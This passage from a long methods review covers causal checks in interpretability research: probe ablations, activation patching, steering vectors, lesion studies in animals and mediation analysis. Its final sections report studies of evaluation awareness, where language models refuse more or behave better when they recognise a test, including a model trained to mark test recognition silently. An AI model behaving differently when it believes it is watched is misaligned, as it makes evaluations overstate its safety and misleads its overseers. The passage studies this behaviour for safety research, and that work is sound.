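To correct for this, the author found the direction along which the examples varied most within each class, removed it, and took the difference of averages again. Variation within a class cannot be due to the class, so a confound such as formality may show up there. In Gemma-2, the corrected direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points, whereas the original had raised them by 3. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.54 in Gemma-2 and at least 0.92 in the two Llama-3 cases, where the original direction already worked.

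Confounding in the averages cannot explain why logistic regression failed for sycophancy in Llama-3. One possible reason is that logistic regression gives weight to any activations that help separate the examples, including ones the model does not use for the behaviour. The study covered only four combinations of model and behaviour, too few to estimate how often either method fails. Its results are still a reason to test silencing separately, because success at the other two tasks did not guarantee success at silencing.

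### Whether the null applies to the information

Each failed intervention in these studies concerns a particular direction at a particular place. The model may hold the same information in several forms.

If a layer stores a property twice and a researcher removes only the copy that the probe reads, the model's answers may stay the same because it can still use the other copy. The property then looks unused, even if every answer depends on it. Similarly, removing an attention head can leave the answers unchanged if a backup head takes over.

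In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on the remaining activations. In every case tested, the new probe was as accurate as the original, so the removal had not erased the information. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. Representations that had seemed irrelevant turned out to account for most of the task performance. Training a new probe after an ablation takes little compute, and without this check a null result is weak evidence about whether the model needs the information.

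The problem affects how to interpret a study of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one high-level and one low-level. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes on these states while the network solved Sudoku puzzles and mazes. After the last of 16 rounds of updates, probes classified with about 88 per cent accuracy whether a digit broke the rules of Sudoku by repeating another in its row, column or box.

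Removing a probe's direction had about as little effect as removing a random direction. The high-level state as a whole clearly mattered, because setting it to zero in every round lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, from about 82 per cent.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state. Two of their other results support this over the idea that the network ignores the rules. Removing the 50 most active patterns found by a sparse autoencoder lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. For some properties of mazes, probes trained on different random samples were about equally accurate but found nearly perpendicular directions. For example, probes for whether a cell was near the goal reached about 85 per cent accuracy, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.06. If several such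 directions all carry information about the same property, removing one leaves the others almost intact.

In a network that applies the same layers several times, a later pass can also restore what an earlier one lost. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an example in a model called Ouro. Removing the direction for a single concept during the second pass left all 42 tested answers unchanged, but removing a set of ten directions during the same pass left only 6 unchanged.

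A network may also encode information in a way that no single direction captures. Suppose a property is present when two activations have the same sign and absent when they have opposite signs. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, neither activation predicts the property alone, and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases. A later layer can still compute the property by combining the two activations nonlinearly. Jiang's method relies on linear probes and would miss such a code. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, nonlinear probes read some properties of maze paths from the low-level state up to 17 percentage points more accurately than linear probes. At least part of the information there is therefore encoded nonlinearly.

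Some directions do pass a strict test, such as the one that Jalal-Kamali removed from all 80 layers of a model. In one half of the data, 14 answers stopped showing the behaviour and 2 began to, while in the other half 18 stopped and none began. The random control changed the wording of most answers, so it was strong enough to affect the output. The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, unlike the unstable directions for mazes. This agreement suggests that the data determine one main direction, which makes a null result for it more meaningful.

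Models can also differ in how much they use information that can be read from their internal activity. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models represent relations between a category and its members, and found directions in all four from which the relation could be read. In two Llama models, these directions also had a fairly strong influence on which words the model predicted, but in Qwen3 14B their influence was often weak, even though the relation could be read from them with reasonable accuracy.

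### Why it matters for prediction

Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do might not care whether a signal is a cause or a by-product of the behaviour. Xun argues similarly that a probe can give early warning even where steering fails. This is reasonable as long as new inputs resemble the ones used to train the probe. If they don't, a by-product may no longer predict the behaviour, because whatever connected the two in the training examples may be missing.

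Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct on five tasks, including working out which of two people a sentence refers to, recalling facts, and judging whether a price fell within a given range. They made two unfamiliar versions of each task, for instance by changing the currency symbol, translating the prompt or adding typos.

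Earlier research had identified intermediate variables that the model uses in these tasks, such as whether a price is above the lower limit. Huang and colleagues located such a variable inside the model by patching its representation from one prompt into another and checking that the answer changed as expected.

Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses the same kind of patching to predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt is right. The researchers take the variable's representation from the new prompt and insert it into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If those answers change in the way the variable requires, the model probably computed the variable properly for the new prompt, and its original answer is more likely to be right.

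In the price task, an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar inputs, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency symbol changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.63, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. Someone who compared the methods only on familiar inputs would have chosen the probe, even though it did much worse when the symbol changed.

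Counterfactual simulation raised the average AUROC across the ten unfamiliar versions by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, and it did best in eight of them. But it differs from an ordinary probe in both its procedure and the features it uses, so a cleaner comparison is between two probes trained in the same way, one on the last token and one at the site of the causal variable. The probe at the causal site had a higher AUROC in six of the ten versions, by an average of about 0.11. The two probes were practically equal in the other four, which came from a multiple-choice test and an instruction-following task, where the last token can itself be on the causal route.

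The advantage is smallest where researchers know least about how the model solves the task. On familiar multiple-choice questions, the model's own confidence predicted its errors about as well as any internal feature. With longer instructions, confidence in the answer scored 0.93 as a predictor, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation. The method also requires researchers to find the causal variables first, whereas an ordinary probe needs only labelled examples.

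## Interventions that change more than their target

The experiments in the last three sections assume that the researcher changed the response R and nothing else that affects the behaviour B. If the intervention S also changes another variable X, and X affects B, the graph has two routes:

S → R → B

S → X → B

S is then a common cause of R and B, so the intervention brings back the confounding that it should have removed. Suppose that B = bR + cX, and that the intervention raises R by r and X by x. B rises by br + cx, and a researcher who credits all of this to R will estimate the effect of one unit of R as

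b + c(x/r)

The second term is the error. Randomising the trials does not remove it, because X changes on exactly the trials on which R does.

X can also lie downstream of R, as in S → R → X → B. In that case R does cause B, but perhaps only because X stops working properly when R changes suddenly. The experiment correctly shows whether R matters at that moment, but the researcher may still be wrong about what R contributes.

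### Silencing one area can upset another

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected muscimol into the part of motor cortex controlling the paw each rat used most. In all five rats, the timing of the presses and the paths of the paw deteriorated badly. But rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still do the task.

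The researchers found this mismatch by accident. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who supervised the work, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting muscimol, then decided to destroy the area with a toxin to see what would happen. Ten days later, without any practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly. Muscimol had disrupted the same rat's performance, even at the lowest dose used in the study.

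Stimulating motor cortex with flashes of light at the first lever press also disrupted the sequence, even though the flashes were too weak to move a resting rat's paw.

To find out why, Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, because the brain circuit for birdsong is much better understood. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Five birds sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after Nif was destroyed on both sides. Five others received muscimol in Nif and began to sing within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC.

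The drug probably did not affect the song by leaking into HVC. The same dose injected 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, which is closer to HVC, had no effect on the song, while a third of the dose in Nif had much the same effect as the full one. It remains possible that HVC stopped working properly when it suddenly lost its input from Nif.

The researchers tested this by recording from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. In four birds, the lesion removed more than 80 per cent of Nif. HVC activity between songs dropped at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, which means that about 63 per cent of the loss was recovered in that time. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and the HVC firing pattern was back to normal by the third, apart from the usual drift in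 such recordings. Across all the lesioned birds, HVC activity changed more when the lesion had destroyed more of Nif.

Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC cells adjust their own excitability to keep their activity at its usual level. Suppose a cell fires when its input reaches 10, and it gets 8 from other HVC cells and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8 and stays silent, but if it gradually lowers its threshold to 7, it will fire again. In a simulated chain of such cells, removing Nif made the song slower and more likely to break off early until the cells had adjusted. The real birds' songs changed in both ways and then recovered. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

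### Comparing acute and lasting removal

Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area's activity at the time but the area supplies no essential information. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Temporarily silencing either kind of area can disrupt the behaviour, so an acute deficit shows that the behaviour depended on the area's activity at that moment, but not whether the area was permissive or instructive.

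If the behaviour survives permanent removal of an area, the area may have been only permissive, but another circuit may have taken over its function. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, reports that a monkey that permanently loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus has only a temporary deficit in eye movements, whereas losing both causes a lasting one. Either area can support eye movements without the other, so recovery after one lesion does not show that the missing area had contributed nothing.

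The rats cannot have relearned their movements, because they did not practise and the movements returned in the same idiosyncratic form. It is harder to rule out a backup that needs no practice. Slonina and colleagues also point out that permanent lesions have side effects. A lesion can cut fibres that pass through the area, damage the blood supply to neighbouring areas, and cause cells in connected areas to die.

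Inactivating LIP initially biased the monkeys' choices, and the bias then faded. Researchers attributed the fading to compensation by other cells, but a downstream area recovering from the sudden loss of its input could have produced the same curve. The evidence from MT is less open to this objection, because performance recovered when the dots were shown in a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected. A general disruption downstream would probably have impaired those judgements too.

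Recording from other areas is the most direct check. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* describes monkeys that received muscimol in primary motor cortex and had trouble grasping. Cells in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres changed activity as soon as the trouble began, so researchers who recorded only at the injection site would have missed much of the drug's effect. Watkins de Jong et al. (2023) note that experiments that control cells with light seldom include recordings, and that any recordings seldom extend beyond the illuminated site.

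### Edits that are incomplete or unselective

A language model's activations carry many properties at once, often in overlapping directions. An edit aimed at one property can therefore change another, for example if a direction for recognising tests overlaps with one for refusal. An edit can also fail to remove all of the property it targets.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both faults. They call an edit *complete* if it fully changes the target property, and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. They studied BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy", singular) but not that of the noun just before the gap ("keys", plural).

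Researchers cannot use the probe that guided an edit to check whether the edit worked, because the edit was designed to change that probe's reading. Canby and colleagues therefore trained separate *validation probes* on different sentences, chosen so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated. They fed the edited activations to these probes and compared their output probabilities with those a perfect edit would give. The distance δ between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences.

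A *counterfactual* edit changes singular to plural, so the validation probe should then give plural a probability of 1. Completeness is 1 − δ, where δ is the distance between the probe's output and its target. After a *removal* edit, the probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. The distance from that target can be at most 0.5, so completeness for removal is 1 − 2δ. Selectivity is 1 − δ/m, where δ is here the change in the probe's output for the other property and m is the largest change possible.

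Suppose that after a removal edit the probe still gives singular a probability of 0.8. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is 0.4. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is again 0.3, out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call *reliability*:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

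In this example it is 0.5. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so an edit that changes nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

These are the scores for four of the six methods in BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
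| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the repeated projection used in amnesic probing. AlterRep uses the same classifiers, but it moves the activations to the other side of each classifier's boundary instead of projecting them onto it. The difference in reliability therefore comes from the type of edit. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three.

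Removal scored badly because it was incomplete, although it was about twice as selective as the nonlinear counterfactual methods and slightly more selective than AlterRep. If behaviour stays the same after a removal edit, that may be because much of the property remains. The nonlinear edits change the target thoroughly, but they also change the other noun (their selectivity is about 0.4), so a change in behaviour could come from either.

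Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Every English subject in these sentences is singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to an activation with the number removed. The validation probes were therefore never trained on such activations and may classify them poorly. Canby and colleagues regard this as a problem with the idea of removal itself. But they also found that edits with higher reliability scores generally caused larger drops in BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb, which suggests that the scores are at least partly valid.

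Their results come from one model and one point of grammar, and the selectivity measure covers only one other property, the second noun's number. Researchers can measure selectivity only for properties they think to test, so an edit that leaves that number intact could still disturb tense or topic.

### A patch through a route that is normally unused

An edit can also change behaviour by a route the model does not use in ordinary operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It requires a *disconnected* direction, which varies between prompts but does not affect anything later in the model, and a *dormant* direction, which would affect the output if it changed but stays the same on all ordinary prompts.

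Suppose a component has two activations, (a, b), which are (2, 0) on prompt 1 and (−2, 0) on prompt 2. The next layer ignores a and adds b to the score for some answer. Because a is disconnected and b is dormant (0 on both prompts), the component doesn't influence which answer the model gives.

Now patch from prompt 1 into prompt 2, but only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projection onto v is √2 on prompt 1 and −√2 on prompt 2, a difference of 2√2. Adding 2√2 times v to (−2, 0) gives

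(−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The score rises by 2, because b now has a value that it never takes on either prompt. The difference in a supplied the size of the change, and the patch transferred half of it to b. Other patches into prompt 2 give:

| What the patch copies | Activations afterwards | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (2, 0) | 0 |
| a only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| b only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
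| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | +2 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −2) | −2 |

Copying the whole state shows that the component does not supply the model with information about which prompt it is reading, although a researcher who tried only the direction v would conclude that it does.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the drink. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but, according to earlier work, contributes little. It is a likely place for the illusion because it maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, which leaves at least three quarters of the activation dimensions disconnected.

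The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

| Place | Everything | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Full output of layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

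Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference, while patching only the learned direction nearly halved it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction should have made no difference, but it eliminated most of the effect. A direction learned in the full output of layer 8, where the name signal is known to pass, kept most of its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues accept this second direction as a faithful representation and reject the first.

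### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard the effect as a fact about how networks distribute information. Inputs move a network's activations in many directions, and there is no reason the next layer should respond to all of them, so even a good representation can have a disconnected part.

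Their main example is a network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the true carrier of x and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory, although patching along either has the same effect. Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third unit. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the remainder alone raises it only to 1.8, 20 per cent of that change, so the test would reject the unit that Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier.

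The figure of 20 per cent depends on using the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally means scaling it to length 1 first, and the remainder then gives an output of 5 as well. The illusory direction's remainder also gives 5 when scaled, because the network's only output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1) and both remainders point that way. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's general argument even though the calculation does not. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the three axes would swap the roles.

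Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They write that comparable measures in their own studies are commonly around 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the model's answer in this task, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

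The strongest evidence in the dispute comes from copying the MLP's entire state from one prompt to the other, which doesn't require splitting the direction. This does not push the model towards the other name, so the MLP as a whole does not normally carry that signal to the output. The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel, like the two diagonals in the table above. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

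### Learned directions that outdo the whole state

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made the comparison with the whole state systematic. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the two-dimensional example, the effects are +2 and −2, which add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

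One study compared DAS directions with whole-state patches in six small models, at 18,221 places, each a region of the sentence at one layer. The DAS direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, patching the direction changed the output although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a patch to another region. Most of these effects were small.

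Researchers patched a small Qwen model's layer 10 activation at the word "cherished" in a film review. Patching the whole state moved the answer 0.09 times as far as changing the entire input did, while patching only the learned direction moved it 0.86 times as far. When they held the model's attention fixed, the learned direction's effect also fell to 0.09, which showed that the patch had worked largely by making later positions attend more to that word.

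The excess came mostly from DAS's usual training objective, which rewards larger effects and so favours directions whose effect the rest of the state counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, the directions' effects stayed close to it. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore partly a product of how the direction was trained. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside it, which takes only a few extra runs.

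This check measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot establish that a direction is genuine. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The layer 8 direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent.

### States that the model does not produce itself

Steering can take a model even further from its usual activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether a steering vector recreates the state the model would reach by itself or produces the same answer another way.

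The researchers began with a case in which they could tell whether a model computes from an edited value. They trained seven-billion-parameter language models to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed this bit in the activations but left the written text alone. A model that computes from the edited value should apply the next move to the edited state. The models did so in 80 and 91 per cent of cases in two versions of the puzzle, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind.

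The edit might merely have supplied an answer. To check, the researchers kept the edit the same and changed the next move, and the model's next state changed accordingly. They also ran a restoration test. In one version, cutting a single attention link removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect, and restoring what that link would have contributed brought the effect back. If the cut had removed the effect by damaging something else, restoring that one contribution would not have been enough.

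They then tested *function vectors*, steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A Qwen model had to change verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model had to translate from English to Spanish. Each test prompt contained examples with their answers shuffled, so it no longer showed the task. A matching prompt had the same examples with the right answers.

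For reference, the researchers copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. They scored each other intervention by its share of the resulting gain in the score for the right answer over the alternative:

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
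| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The steering vectors worked only at sizes far outside the normal range. Their usual strength was 77 times the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Putting the model's own activation in the same place did almost nothing. Successful steering did not recreate the state that the model normally reaches at that layer.

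The models may still hold such a state elsewhere, because the researchers patched only the last token and later layers could attend to the shuffled examples earlier in the prompt. They also chose tasks, layers and strengths at which steering worked well, so the results do not show how often effective steering is this unnatural.

In Llama, none of four other directions of the same length scored above 0.09, so the effect was specific to the vector. In Qwen, three related directions of that length, including the vector for another task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67, higher than the 0.54 for the task's own vector. A random direction scored 0.18. If the random direction had been the only control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

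The study also suggests measuring steering strength against the usual variation along the emotion vector, since that comparison would show whether the steered state is natural. Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.05 relative to the length of the whole activation vector. Most of that length may be the same on every prompt, so the push could still be many times larger than the usual variation along the emotion vector.

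### A failed direction as a negative control

A random direction is a weak control because it has nothing to do with the data. A stricter control is a direction that researchers found by the same procedure as the one being tested, but which failed validation. If removing it changes the behaviour just as much, removing directions found this way probably has a general effect on the model.

Aamir and Bin Adil used such a control in their study of models that abandon correct answers when a user objects. They decided in advance to accept a direction only if it distinguished giving in from holding firm with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fitting. They then removed three directions, each from the model in which they had found it:

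| Model | AUROC | Validation | Change in switches to a wrong answer, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.778 | Passed | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.632 | Failed | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.710 | Passed | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that removing a direction does not cause a general disturbance in models and that the effect in the 7-billion-parameter model is specific, but the evidence is thin. Removing the failed direction lowered the rate by 2.1 points, almost half as much as removing the accepted one, and the two intervals overlap widely. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the difference between the effects at 2.7 points, with an interval from about −3 to +8. Although one effect is statistically significant and the other is not, the study cannot show that they differ.

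The control also comes from a smaller model, which might respond differently to the same kind of damage. A failed direction from another layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, or one fitted to shuffled labels, would have been a closer match.

Removing the direction could also change the model's first answer, before the user objected, so the study compared only questions that the model got right both with and without the edit. The share of cases in which the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned its answer without committing to another barely changed, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, so the edit did not reduce wrong answers by making the model evasive.

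### What remains when a check is missing

Each kind of off-target effect calls for its own check. Without that check, a narrower conclusion usually survives:

| Possible problem | Check | What the experiment supports without it |
|---|---|---|
| A drug or current reaches nearby tissue | Inject just outside the target; use a smaller dose | The behaviour depends on something in this region |
| A downstream area stops working properly | Record there; compare acute with lasting removal | The behaviour needs this activity at the time, perhaps only as a permissive input |
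| An edit changes other properties | Read those properties with separate probes; make random edits that are equally disruptive | The edit changes the behaviour, by way of the target or something else |
| Removing a component damages others | Restore only that component's contribution | The removal changes the behaviour |
| A patch opens a dormant route | Patch the whole state; drop the disconnected part | The direction can control the output |
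| The activation is outside its natural range | Steer by natural amounts; copy in a natural activation | A strong push can produce the behaviour |

Steering studies now commonly compare against random directions and test several strengths, but these checks do not address most of these problems. Comparing against a random direction of equal length does not show which other properties the real one changed. Testing several strengths does not help if even the weakest is far above the natural range, and researchers often choose the strength by its effect on behaviour, as Raj did. Validation probes are less common than they could be, because there was no generally accepted way to score an edit before Canby and colleagues proposed one.

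A developer who wants to stop a model from giving in to users can use a direction that changes behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use, provided that tests on other tasks show no harm. Monitoring the model with the same direction requires evidence that the model normally uses it, because a dormant direction does not vary on ordinary prompts, and a disconnected one can vary without affecting what the model does.

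## Tracing the route from activity to behaviour

An edit can change behaviour by a route other than the one a researcher claims. For example, if weakening a "test awareness" direction makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the direction may have overlapped with one for refusal. A comparison with random directions would not reveal this, so the researcher has to find out how much of the effect passes through test awareness.

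### Total, direct and indirect effects

A *mediator* M is a variable through which R affects B. It allows three definitions:

- The *total effect* of R is the change in B when a researcher raises R by one unit and lets everything downstream respond.
- The *direct effect* is the change in B when the researcher raises R but holds M at the value it had before.
- The *indirect effect* is the change in B when R stays where it was and M moves to the value that the higher R would have given it.

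Take a linear example:

M = 0.5R + noise

B = 0.3R + 0.4M + noise

Raising R by one unit raises M by 0.5, which raises B by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The same increase in R also raises B by 0.3 without going through M. The total effect on B is 0.5, and 40 per cent of it passes through M.

In the example from Weichwald and Peters, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the equations are linear. Suppose instead that M copies R, both are either 0 or 1, and B occurs only if both are 1. Changing R from 0 to 1 makes B occur, so the total effect is 1. But B does not occur if the researcher holds either M or R at 0, so the direct and indirect effects are both 0. If either R or M were enough to produce B, the two effects would each be 1 and add up to 2. In a nonlinear system, the share of an effect that passes through M therefore depends on what the researcher held fixed.

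### When something else affects the mediator

Researchers can often set R but only measure M. They then estimate the effect of M on B by comparing cases with the same R and different M. The estimate is correct only if nothing unmeasured affects both M and B, and that assumption fails more often than any other in this kind of analysis. Randomising R doesn't make the assumption true, because other things also change M, and they may affect B too.

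To see the size of the error, add an unmeasured variable U to the example:

M = 0.5R + U + noise

B = 0.3R + 0.4M + cU + noise

Let U and the noise in M each have variance 1. Among cases with the same R, U is on average half a unit higher when M is one unit higher. M therefore appears to raise B by 0.4 + c/2:

| Effect of U on B (c) | Apparent effect of M | Apparent indirect effect | Apparent direct effect |
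|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The true effects are the same in every row, and the researcher always gets the total effect right, but could still conclude from the data that none of it passes through M, or all of it. If M is a model's suspicion that it is being tested and B is refusal, U might be how blatantly harmful the request is, which could raise both.

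In a network, researchers can set M as well as R, which cuts the arrow from U to M. They still have to find M and change it without changing anything else.

### Patching step by step

Patching is the usual way to set a mediator in a language model:

1. Choose two prompts, a source and a target, that differ in one respect and lead to different answers.
2. Run the source prompt and save the activation at one layer and token.
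3. Run the target prompt and record the model's score for the answer.
4. Run the target prompt again, replace the activation at the same place with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the new score with the scores from the two ordinary runs.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, express the result as a fraction:

effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

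If the source scores 6, the target −2 and the patched run 2, the effect is 4/8 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's output.

The same tool separates direct from indirect effects. Copying only M from the source run into the target run gives the indirect effect. Copying R while holding M at its target-run value gives the direct effect. The values needed for both come from the ordinary runs.

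Guo and colleagues studied a model trained to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt. They patched activations between prompts with the same hint but different answers, and measured how each patch affected both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across layers and tokens. The correlation was 0.53 in a comparison model trained without a penalty for changes in its ordinary answers.

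Guo and colleagues infer that the trained model uses the same activations to answer and to explain. An early activation could affect both through separate computations, so this sharing does not show that the answer mediates the explanation. To test for mediation, a researcher could patch the early activation while holding the later steps that produce the answer at their original values.

### Why patched values are more natural

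Patching inserts a value that the model computed on a real prompt, so it avoids the unnaturally large changes that steering can make. The patched value may still not fit the activations around it, and patching along a single direction can activate a route that is normally inactive, as it seems to have done in GPT-2 small.

The conclusion can depend on which replacement is used. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, studied a chess model that does part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. Replacing these vectors with one fixed vector, or adding random noise of matching size, left the model's performance unchanged. When the vectors were set to zero, only 1 per cent of its moves were legal before reinforcement learning, and 9 per cent after it. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the model relied on what the vectors contained, but the other results suggest that the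 zeros themselves disrupted it.

### Changing only the prompt

Rewording a prompt is the easiest intervention, and it keeps every activation natural because the model computes each one from the text. But it changes many internal variables at once, so it shows the total effect of the rewording on behaviour and little about the route that effect takes through the model.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put the sign § in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of answers containing the sign rose from 5.0 to 94.3 per cent when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) described the conversation as an evaluation. With the same change, the share rose from 14.8 to 62.1 per cent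 on real user conversations, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave.

The sentence clearly affects the sign on most kinds of prompt. The intended route is that the model recognises a test, but its training documents had linked the sign to evaluations, so the word alone might have been enough to produce the sign on some prompts. If the sentence also made the model refuse more, there would be even more possible routes, because it might make the model more cautious, more formal or more attentive to its instructions.

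Deleting text has the same weakness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing "metacognitive instructions" from system prompts eliminates awareness of tests even in capable models. Instructions about how to think could influence much else in the model's reasoning, so a change in behaviour after their removal could not be attributed to the loss of awareness alone.

### Evaluation awareness and refusal

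*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test makes it look safer than it will be in ordinary use. Researchers can easily count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. They also look for *unspoken awareness*, which is recognition that appears in the model's activations but not in its text.

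Mentions of a test do go with safer conduct. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made the model mention tests unusually often, and sampled 500 answers to each:

| What the reasoning says | Share of answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
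| The user is testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some of the gap between "safety" and "no mention" comes from differences between the requests, since it shrinks from 45 percentage points to 35 when each request counts equally. The rest could have a common cause within each answer. For example, an early thought that the request looks like a trick might lead to both a remark about safety testing and a refusal. Or the model might decide to refuse first and then mention a test as one of its reasons.

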